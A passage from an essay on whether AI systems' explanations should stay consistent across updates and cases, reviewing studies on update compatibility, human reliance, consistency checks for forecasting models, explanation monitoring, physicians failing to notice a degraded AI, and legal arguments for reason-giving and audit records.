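An operator who learned the new pattern perfectly would be back at 1,000 and would handle only 150 cases alone instead of 200. How quickly an operator learns it depends on feedback. CAJA's players found out after every round whether they had been right, but a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Even an operator who notices a new error may be unable to tell why the new version decides the case differently,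 a problem called update opacity.

Some new errors do no harm. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible for a particular user if the new version is right on every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. If the operator in the example had already been handling those 60 cases alone, the new errors would not have harmed the team's performance. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each one trusts, but the stricter requirement that an update introduce no new errors protects every user, whatever their mental model. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes to meeting this requirement.

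#### Penalizing new errors

Ordinary training does little to keep the compatibility score high. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to systems that predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital, and whether a borrower will fail to repay. For each task, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The new versions all performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Most routine updates add less data than this, so a hospital or bank may usually see higher scores.

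The cause lies in how developers train models. They minimize a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, and the usual loss takes no account of what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

Here L is the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the new version assigns to the right answer. D equals L if the old version got the case right and 0 if it did not. The developer chooses λ_c, the weight of the penalty. With λ_c = 1, the loss doubles on every case the old version got right. If the new version assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 on a case the old version got wrong and 1.39 on a case it got right.

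By raising λ_c, developers could increase compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance. Increasing it further made the model clearly less accurate. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were unreliable.

CAJA's players saw Marvin's labels and the results of their own choices, but no explanations for the labels. An update could have a compatibility score of 1 and still change the explanation for every case. The experiments give good evidence that an operator with an outdated mental model makes mistakes, but they did not test whether a change in explanations alone can cause those mistakes.

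### Changing the explanations alone

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested this by changing a system's explanations while holding its recommendations fixed. In their first experiment, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject the researchers expected them to know little about. Each mushroom was described by five features, such as cap texture and gill spacing. Participants made a guess, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that SHAP ranked as contributing most to it, and then gave a final answer.

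In phase 1, all participants saw the same 15 mushrooms and used the same version of the AI. Wang and Yin chose mushrooms that repeated three patterns, so that participants could form a mental model. In one pattern, the AI predicted "poisonous" for mushrooms with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. The researchers then announced an update, asked participants some questions, and made them wait ten seconds to make the update seem real.

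In phase 2, participants judged 15 more mushrooms with one of three retrained versions of the AI. Wang and Yin picked mushrooms on which every version, old and new, made the same prediction, so only the highlighted features could differ. They measured similarity by top-k feature agreement, with k = 2, which averaged 1.0 for the high-similarity group, 0.6 for the medium group and 0.1 for the low group. The AI was right on 10 of the 15 mushrooms in phase 1 and 12 of the 15 in phase 2, but participants never learned which predictions were right.

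Wang and Yin then repeated the experiment twice with loan applications, where people can fall back on common sense. In a pilot, 184 workers had consistently rated the applicant's income, credit score and loan amount as most relevant to default, and the applicant's state, the month of the loan and the month the applicant first opened a credit account as least relevant. In one experiment, the phase 1 explanations cited the least relevant features, so the less similar the new explanations were, the more sensible they looked. The other experiment started with sensible explanations, and the less similar new ones looked odd.

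The table compares the low-similarity group with the high-similarity group after the update. The differences are in standard deviations, and the trust figures refer to the change in reported trust between phases.

| Experiment | Participants | Feature agreement (high, medium, low) | Noticed a change in explanations | Reported trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 | +0.20 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
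| Loans, odd reasons first | 394 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.07 | +0.42 | +0.27 | no reliable difference |
| Loans, sensible reasons first | 412 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.03 | no reliable difference | −0.20 | no reliable difference |

Participants generally noticed the changes, but the effects were modest. For mushrooms, the medium group's difference of 0.23 was reliable, while the interval for the low group just included zero. When the loan explanations began with sensible reasons, the difference was reliable only among participants who correctly answered all three questions about the phase 1 patterns.

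Participants reported more trust when the new reasons better fitted what they already believed. Explanations changed by about the same amount in the two loan experiments, but trust rose in one and fell in the other. Across all participants, the 95 per cent intervals for both effects on trust just include zero (−0.004 to 0.530 and −0.412 to 0.015). The effects were larger and clearer among those who answered all three questions correctly, at +0.52 and −0.52. Reported satisfaction changed in the same directions.

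Wang and Yin measured reliance as the share of final answers that matched the AI's. They found no reliable effect on it in any of the experiments, even among the participants who best understood the old version.

Wang and Yin also examined how a changed explanation might lead to a change in trust, using only the participants with three correct answers. Those who noticed more change tended to believe that the new version was more accurate, perhaps because people are used to hearing that newer versions of products are better. In the loan experiment where the explanations changed from sensible reasons to odd ones, a worse fit with participants' own knowledge had the opposite effect. These opposing effects could partly cancel out, so a lack of overall change in trust does not mean that participants ignored the explanations.

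### Harmless change or missed warning

The steady reliance could mean that changed explanations do little harm. In phase 2, the AI was right on 12 of 15 cases whichever version a participant used, so participants had no reason to rely on one version less than another and lost nothing by relying on the AI as before. Wang and Yin add that their changes were unusually obvious, and that subtler changes in real systems would probably affect reliance even less.

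A less comforting reading is that the participants had a warning and failed to act on it. To make the medium-similarity version of the mushroom AI, Wang and Yin retrained it mostly on mushrooms with smooth caps. Cap texture then had almost no predictive value, so the model largely stopped using it. Real updates can go wrong in the same way when new training data are biased. The changed explanations were therefore a symptom of skewed data, and the new version might have made new errors on a wider range of mushrooms. Similarly, a bank employee ought to check a system's recommendations more carefully if its explanations stop citing income and start citing the month of the loan. Participants in that position reported somewhat less trust, but accepted the recommendations about as often.

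Because the recommendations never changed, the experiments can't distinguish between these readings. A better test would vary explanations and errors separately. Some participants would get new explanations with the old errors, some new errors with the old explanations, and others both or neither. If operators use changed explanations as a warning, those who get both changes should catch more of the new errors than those who get only new errors. If changed explanations disrupt the operator's mental model, participants who get only new explanations should make more mistakes than those who get neither change.

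The experiments also gave participants little chance to build a mental model that a change in explanations could disrupt. A session took about 12 minutes, each correct answer earned a bonus of at most 4 cents, and there was no feedback. Only 98 of the 361 mushroom participants answered all three questions about the old version correctly, and the proportions for loans were similar (112 of 394 and 120 of 412). The changes in explanation may have been as large as any operators are likely to meet, but participants had only 15 cases in which to form habits before the change. A nurse who has read the same reason on forty alerts might react more strongly. Each similarity group also had only about 120 to 140 people, so the experiments could have missed a small effect on reliance.

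In Wang and Yin's study, the explanations changed because the underlying model had changed, so the results provide little evidence about explanations that vary between runs of the same version. Unlike a real update, this variation gives operators nothing new to learn about the system's policy. It might confuse them more than an update would, or they might learn to ignore the explanations.

There is currently better evidence that new errors after an update harm teams than that new explanations do. The need to predict a system is therefore a stronger reason to preserve its correct decisions through an update than to preserve its explanations. Explanations could still matter a good deal if they help operators find the new errors.

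### Evidence from professionals

Wang and Yin warn against applying their results to experts or to life-and-death decisions, but few studies have tested experts. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. Seven studies reported that measures meant to improve reliance had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect, and six found no clear effect.

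*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the invented hospital example. The researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning of a patient's deterioration. In one scenario, two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert. One method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. In a second scenario, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

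The clinicians did not worry much about these conflicts, provided the alert was accurate. Most said an alert would prompt them to review the patient, and they would weigh it against everything else they knew. One senior doctor said he could think of many cases in which different evidence led to the same conclusion. But three participants wanted the tool to avoid ambiguous factors, which could cause confusion, and twelve linked their trust to how well the tool agreed with their own thinking.

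This tolerance makes sense for people who will examine the patient anyway, because the premise that operators cannot check every case does not hold for them. Rahman and colleagues also used only correct alerts, so the interviews leave out the situation that matters most to the argument, when the system is wrong. A clinician may react differently to conflicting reasons for a false alarm, or to the lack of an alert for a deteriorating patient. The conflicts were between explanation methods rather than between versions, and the interviews recorded what clinicians said they would do rather than what they did.

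Measurements of clinicians' behaviour also suggest that explanations have a limited effect on reliance. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) reported on clinicians who made estimates alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The predictions reduced their errors. Adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance or reported trust, although clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others. The study did not test the effect of changing explanations that clinicians already knew.

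Professionals do override correct advice, but often for other reasons. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, also from 2025, tested AI assistance for doctors examining the oesophagus. The doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 per cent of the cases displayed. Experienced examiners were more likely than others to switch to a wrong answer, and they remained more confident whether or not the AI was right. The study suggests that they preferred their own expertise, which would lead to wrong overrides even if every explanation were consistent.

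Professionals may also fail to learn when a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians saw each patient's result straight after deciding whether to treat them.

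They nevertheless gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients with the "high" label and only 56 per cent of those with the "low" label. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones.

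CAJA's players mostly learned to tell when Marvin was wrong, but they found out after each round whether his label was correct. A physician can tell almost nothing about whether a label is right from one patient's recovery. The physicians' situation was more like the version of CAJA in which Marvin made errors both inside and outside the described group, where players hardly learned at all. The physicians also had less evidence about "low" patients because they treated fewer of them. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 17 "low" patients, few enough that the observed recovery rate would quite often differ from the true one by ten percentage points or more.

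Vinas and colleagues accept that it may have been reasonable for doctors facing an unknown disease to defer to the AI, since they probably assumed that someone had already validated it. Still, the doctors deferred to a label that came with no reasons, so it is hard to believe that a change in reasons alone would have led many of them to override it.

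## The argument that contradictions reveal faults

An operator who can't tell whether a decision is right may still see that two explanations conflict. Suppose the hospital alert fires for two patients with almost identical readings, but the screen gives heart rate as the reason for one and breathing rate for the other. The nurse may have to wait hours to learn whether either patient is deteriorating, but she can see the conflict at once. If the explanations for such similar cases normally match, the conflict is evidence of a fault, such as a loose sensor or a botched update. Unlike the argument from prediction, this argument doesn't require the nurse to have learned when the system errs. She needs only two explanations and a rough idea of how often explanations for similar cases agree.

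The argument is strongest when two decisions conflict. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for questions whose correct answers must obey some rule, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it gives 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the conflict doesn't show which. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that when nobody has the correct answers, people can establish only logical consistency.

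Explanations rarely follow such strict rules. The counterfactual explanations for patients A and C, for example, cited different readings and were both true. A conflict between explanations is therefore evidence of a fault but not proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how often explanations conflict when nothing is wrong.

### What a conflict is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 alerts are based on a corrupted reading, and that the nurse compares each alert's explanation with the one for a similar earlier patient. The two explanations conflict for 60 per cent of the alerts based on corrupted readings. In one hospital, explanations are steady, and only 1 per cent of sound alerts produce a conflict. In another, explanations vary for harmless reasons, and 30 per cent of sound alerts produce one.

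| | Steady explanations | Variable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts among the 20 faulty alerts | 12 | 12 |
| Conflicts among the 980 sound alerts | about 10 | 294 |
| Chance that a conflict means a fault | 12/22 = 55% | 12/306 = 4% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of a fault after a conflict = odds before × (conflict rate with a fault / conflict rate without one)

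The odds before a conflict are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The ratio in brackets is 60 in the first hospital and 2 in the second, so the odds after a conflict are 60 to 49 in the first and 2 to 49 in the second.

In the second hospital, the nurse would have to investigate 306 conflicts to find the same 12 faults, and would probably give up long before finishing. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for software that sends doubtful predictions to human experts. Failing to send a wrong prediction for review can harm someone, but reviews are expensive and there may not be enough experts.

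A lack of conflict is only mildly reassuring. With steady explanations, 978 alerts in 1,000 produce no conflict, and 8 of those 978 are faulty. The chance of a fault is therefore 0.8 per cent for an alert without a conflict, compared with 2 per cent for all alerts.

The calculation also shows that more consistency is not always better. Conflicts are informative only if their rate differs between sound and faulty alerts, so explanations should be steady while the system works and change when it breaks. If a developer made the alert reuse the text from the most similar earlier patient, conflicts might fall to 1 per cent among sound and faulty alerts alike. The explanations would then look almost perfectly consistent, but a conflict would not help anyone tell a faulty alert from a sound one.

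### Checks where nobody knows the right answer

Software can look for contradictions much faster than a nurse can. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. People can't reliably judge its evaluation of a single position, but they know that some positions must have equal value. Without pawns or castling, for example, rotating the board makes no difference to who should win. The researchers rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions. For about 180 of them (0.09 per cent), the engine's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position from a master-level game, the engine's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 per cent to 0 after the researchers played the move it had recommended for Black.

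The language models that Fluri and colleagues tested contradicted themselves far more often. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. For 10.9 per cent of the pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80 per cent or more than 120 per cent. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Random variation between runs could explain some of these contradictions, but when the researchers repeated identical forecasting questions, it accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

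Newer models pass some of these checks but fail others. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models ever rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, which it can never be. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did. On a test of whether probabilities move steadily in one direction as some factor increases, the same three models got the direction wrong 29 to 33 per cent of the time.

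A contradiction proves that a model has made a mistake, but an operator also wants to know whether models that contradict themselves more are less accurate overall. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared inconsistency with accuracy across a range of forecasters built on language models. It measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the model. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The paper measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

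How strongly inconsistency correlated with inaccuracy depended heavily on the rule being checked. One rule was that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both P and Q. Violations of this rule correlated with inaccuracy at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the simple rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues add that part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

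They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks they targeted, but not reliably on other checks, and did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. A forecaster that always answers "50 per cent" would pass several of the checks without using any information about the question, which is the same problem as with the hospital alert that reuses old text.

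Improving accuracy first may work better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast and found that its violations on the trading measure fell by 15 per cent overall, although it got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) has the more modest aim of imposing consistency without making forecasts less accurate.

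All these checks compare decisions. To apply them to explanations, someone has to specify when two explanations must agree. Few such rules are beyond dispute, except the rule that explanations must agree when the same version runs the same case again.

### Monitoring explanations over time

Another approach gives up on strict rules and looks for unusual changes across many explanations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a tool that calculates feature attributions for a set of older cases and a set of new ones, using the same model for both. The tool then trains a classifier to tell from the attributions alone whether a case is old or new. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the explanations have not detectably shifted. If it does much better, the model is treating the new cases differently. The tool measures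 the classifier's success by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random new case above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The main attraction of monitoring explanations is speed, because nobody has to wait to learn which decisions were right. *Explanation Shift* (2023) found that monitoring explanations indicated changes in a model's behaviour better than monitoring other kinds of data shift. Amazon and Google offer tools that track feature attributions, according to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024).

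In the invented hospital, such a monitor might have caught version 1's decline early. As doctors gave more patients the drug that slows the heart, fewer patients would have had a heart-rate score of 1/2, even though the alert had not changed. But that number would also have fallen if the ward had admitted healthier patients. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) likewise reports a practitioner saying that a sudden jump in predictions could mean a problem with the population or with the model. *Explanatory Model Monitoring* also cites proofs that nobody can reliably estimate a model's accuracy without correct answers if the data may shift in any way at all. A change in explanations can therefore count as evidence of more errors only if we assume something about the shift.

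#### The Temporal Consistency Index

Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose a single number for how steadily explanations develop. They start with one quantity per period, F_t, such as the median SHAP score for heart rate in week t. From earlier weeks, they predict what F_t should be, giving more weight to recent weeks and allowing for any trend. The surprise in week t is the gap between the actual and predicted values, divided by s, a measure of how widely the values usually spread:

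r_t = (F_t − predicted F_t) / s

Each surprise becomes a penalty between 0 and 1, and the index is one minus the average penalty:

TCI = 1 − average of r_t² / (τ² + r_t²)

The user chooses τ, and a smaller value makes the index more sensitive. With τ = 1, a surprise of 3 gives a penalty of 9/10. If this happens in one week out of five and the other weeks go as predicted, the index is 1 − 0.9/5 = 0.82. The individual penalties also show when the explanations changed.

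An index that allows for trends stays high even if a model's reasons drift steadily in a bad direction, because the prediction drifts with the reasons.

Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data whose patterns changed in a repeating cycle. They trained each model once and then explained its predictions in nine later periods. The models stayed accurate throughout, with AUCs between 0.93 and 1.0, while some explanations changed sharply. They designed the test this way to show that explanations can be unstable even when a model performs well.

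This result is mixed for someone hoping to detect faults. With one of the models, the explanations for one input were most inconsistent in three periods when the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99, not in the three periods when it was lowest, at 0.95 or 0.96. The differences in AUC are small, but nothing in the simulation suggests that the index rises and falls with the number of errors. Ostrowski and colleagues present the index as a way to find instability and leave the cause for someone else to investigate.

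### Systems that are consistently wrong

A system that makes the same mistake every time, for the same stated reason, never contradicts itself. Version 1 of the hospital alert was silent for every patient whose heart the drug had slowed, so a nurse comparing these patients would have found no conflict. In the Bayesian calculation, the conflict rate for such a fault is the same as for sound decisions, so the ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change the probability of a fault. Systematic errors are common in trained models because a gap in the training data affects every similar case.

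*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) describes a monitor that questions an image-reading model in six different ways and raises an alarm when the answers disagree more than before. In one test, it switched off the model's answers about water, whose average error had risen from 6.03 to 9.74. The paper notes that a model can give consistent but incorrect answers, so renewed agreement would not be enough to justify switching them back on.

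Consistency may even be a bad sign in comparisons between models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten language models to produce something with a stated property, then asked each model whether its own output had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct and then have to solve it. The researchers also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

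The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for their scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, a 0.2 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raises the odds of repeating a mistake by about 25 per cent. Within a single AI model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

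With only ten models and no experimental control over their consistency, the study can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Much of the association also came from one test, which checked whether a model would approve its own answer when the reasoning behind it was incomplete. A model that approves almost anything would look consistent on this test and would also tend to miss gaps in medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. Even so, their results are a reason not to assume that the more consistent of two models is safer.

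### Failures that people miss

Operators also have to notice the contradiction and act on it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found some evidence that people do. They gave 308 participants difficult factual questions and answers from an imaginary language model. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. But when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, participants accepted the answer less often than when there was no explanation.

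Only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained such inconsistencies, so the result could partly reflect those particular questions. Each contradiction was within a single explanation, which makes it easier to spot than one between two alerts. Participants in the two studies reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also often did not consider the explanations in detail, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought.

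A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 suggests that even trained professionals can miss a failure much larger than a change of wording. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

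The AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians could answer correctly only by disagreeing with it. They therefore rejected its advice more than half the time, yet most did not report that it had deteriorated. Operators may correct individual errors without concluding that the system is broken, and then nobody will repair it.

Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique often proposed for improving oversight. According to Neely, it did not help, and in the last block this group scored 52 per cent, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent. The trial was a laboratory task involving one skill, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems would. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

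The trial tested whether physicians noticed a failure. It did not test explanation consistency, so it can't show whether conflicting reasons would have alerted more of them. But it does weaken the assumption that operators will spot a fault if the signs are strong enough. So does Wang and Yin's finding that participants noticed changed explanations but kept relying on the AI as before.

One response is to have software compare thousands of decisions and alert the operator only when it finds something unusual. Neely recommends monitoring across the whole organization and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Before relying on its nurses to notice contradictory explanations, a hospital could plant some to test whether the nurses notice them.

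### Whether validated accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think that a well-tested system needs no explanations, which would make the consistency of explanations irrelevant. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out this view before criticizing it. London defends it by arguing that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital gives up accuracy for the sake of explanations, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors are justified in trusting a reliable process even if it is opaque. In their view, experts must also have reason, beyond a good test score, to think the outputs are a sound basis for the decision. A program that predicted criminality from faces would fail this condition however well it scored. Krishnan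 adds that auditors can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without explanations.

As a system improves, acting on a contradiction becomes more likely to do harm. Suppose that thorough testing has cut the share of faulty alerts from 20 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even if the system's explanations were usually steady, only about 6 per cent of the alerts with conflicting explanations would now be faulty. A nurse who overrode all of them would discard about 17 sound alerts for each faulty one.

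Buijsman replies that patients are affected by the final decision, which usually depends on a person as well as the AI. In one study he describes, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent with an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate AI put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. Poor oversight can therefore make outcomes worse even when the AI is more accurate.

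These studies show that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have made little or no difference to reliance in most experiments. He puts more hope in explanations designed to make answers easy to check, and in a study where people solved puzzles with a chatbot. In that study, participants who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after it became less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. According to the paper, this is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

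Buijsman also accepts that concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results once people are using it. So the disagreement is mostly about what happens in practice, and it narrows further once the data shift. Accuracy is measured on past cases, and version 1 of the hospital alert could have passed every test before doctors changed their prescribing. Durán and Jongsma count maintenance as part of reliability, so they could welcome a monitor that tracks explanations between tests, though they would not need to show those explanations to the nurse.

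Buijsman proposes keeping the AI's output separate from the human decision. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined each scan independently, and patients went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. A disagreement therefore led to another check, even though the AI gave no reasons.

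## The argument from audit and equal treatment

Prediction and fault-finding both concern the moment when an operator has to act, but explanations also matter afterwards. A patient's family may ask why nobody answered an alert, or a refused borrower may ask the bank to reconsider, and someone then has to work out how the decision was made. EU administrative law includes a duty to give reasons, which, according to *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, enables people to challenge decisions and courts to review them.

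The case for consistent explanations that starts from this kind of checking combines two claims:

1. An auditor must be able to reconstruct the reason that the system gave at the time.
2. A system should decide cases that are alike in the relevant facts for the same reasons.

The claim about reconstruction supports keeping good records rather than making explanations consistent. If a hospital logged a different explanation for the same patient every hour, an auditor could still establish exactly what each nurse had read. She would need consistency mainly where the log had gaps and she had to generate an explanation again. Only the claim about equal treatment requires explanations to agree with each other.

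Equal treatment applies to explanations as well as decisions. Suppose a bank refuses two applicants with identical finances, and tells one that her income is too low and the other that his credit history is too short. She looks for a better-paid job, while he waits two years. If the bank acted on only one of these reasons, one applicant is wasting time. If either reason alone was enough for refusal, both are true, and the bank should have given each applicant both.

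The test is meaningful only if something outside the system, such as the hospital's written policy or the law, determines which facts are relevant. If the system's own policy determines this, every policy without randomness passes automatically, because it must give the same output for patients who match on everything it uses. Which patients count as alike would also depend on the version of the invented hospital alert. Patients A and C are alike under version 1, which ignores breathing rate, while B and C are alike under version 2, which ignores heart rate.

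### Why a reason applies beyond one case

In his 1995 law review article "Giving Reasons", the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why stating a reason commits a decision-maker beyond the case at hand, an argument he restated in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He starts by observing that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because of high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe one to every similar patient.

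When a court gives a reason, it announces something like a rule, which also covers cases the court has not yet seen. People plan around that rule. Schauer compares giving a reason with promising, because in both cases it is wrong to lead people to rely on something and then take it away. The implicit contract that Myers and Chater find in ordinary conversation is much the same idea.

The commitment is prima facie, meaning it holds unless something outweighs it. In one of Schauer's examples, a man tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend asks him to support another charity that does the same. The man can reply that the two charities differ in some way, or that he has run out of money, but he owes the friend some reply. In court, too, once a reason is on record, a lawyer who wants the judge to depart from it bears the burden of argument.

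An exception to such a commitment needs a reason too, and that reason is just as general as the first. Otherwise decision-makers could make exceptions at will, and the commitment would be worthless. If the hospital alert stays silent for a patient with high lactate and a fast pulse because he has just finished physiotherapy, it should also stay silent for the next patient with those signs who has just finished physiotherapy. The exception adds a condition to the rule, which otherwise still applies.

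Treating cases differently becomes a problem when nobody states the distinction between them. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court barred courts from enforcing private agreements that kept people out of houses because of their race, because state enforcement would make private discrimination the state's own action. That reason also covered racially restrictive wills and the removal of trespassers for racist motives, but the Court did not apply it consistently to such cases. Schauer uses the case to illustrate what lawyers mean by an unprincipled decision.

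Not every decision creates this sort of commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that people do not normally treat their own past choices as a presumption about the next one, except in special circumstances, such as when someone has relied on the earlier choice. Operators often rely on a system's earlier explanations in this way. For example, a nurse may learn to check the pulse first because forty alerts cited heart rate.

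A reason can also bind later decisions without making them easy to predict. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, discusses *Dillon v. Legg*, in which a California court made damages for emotional injury depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, but declined to give a fixed rule for when an injury is foreseeable. A rationale that cites a patient's "overall clinical picture" is similar, since almost any later decision could be made to fit it.

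Commitment also has drawbacks. Schauer notes that a broad reason restricts a court in later cases whose details it cannot foresee, so careful courts often give narrow reasons. Sherwin, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, discusses research suggesting that judges absorbed in a single dispute are prone to several cognitive biases. A reason that suits the case in front of them may then give worse results later. Holding an AI system to an early explanation could likewise extend a mistake to later patients, who would be treated equally but badly.

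### What an auditor needs on file

To check either claim, an auditor needs six things about each decision. For patient B's alert, which version 2 issued with version 1's outdated text, a full record would look like this:

| Item | Patient B's record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Lactate high, heart rate normal, breathing rate high | Whether a faulty reading was to blame |
| System version | Version 2, with the settings of the explanation tool | Which policy produced the alert |
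| Written policy in force | Nurses must see the patient within 15 minutes of an alert | Whether the nurse broke a rule |
| Decision | Alert | Whether the system missed the patient |
| Explanation as shown | "Lactate and heart rate high" | What the nurse had reason to believe |
| Operator action | Checked the pulse, dismissed the alert | Who made the final decision, and when |

Suppose the hospital saved everything except the explanation. Six months later, after the developers have corrected the text, an auditor runs version 2 on patient B's readings. The screen shows "lactate and breathing rate high". This is a better account of why the alert fired, but it makes the nurse look as if she ignored a correct warning. Her decision to check the pulse makes sense only to someone who sees the text she read. The hospital would probably send her for retraining and leave the update procedure unchanged,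 and the next update could mislead another nurse.

A regenerated explanation can differ from the original even if nobody has corrected anything, because SHAP scores and rationales can both vary between runs. The company that hosts a language model may also have withdrawn it. If the auditor has only version 2, she can't reproduce patient A's old alert, because version 2 produces no alert for patient A. Saving the text that appeared on the screen avoids these problems and takes up very little space.

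The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the file. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, describes a ledger that makes editing visible by using SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If c_i is the content of entry i, its fingerprint is
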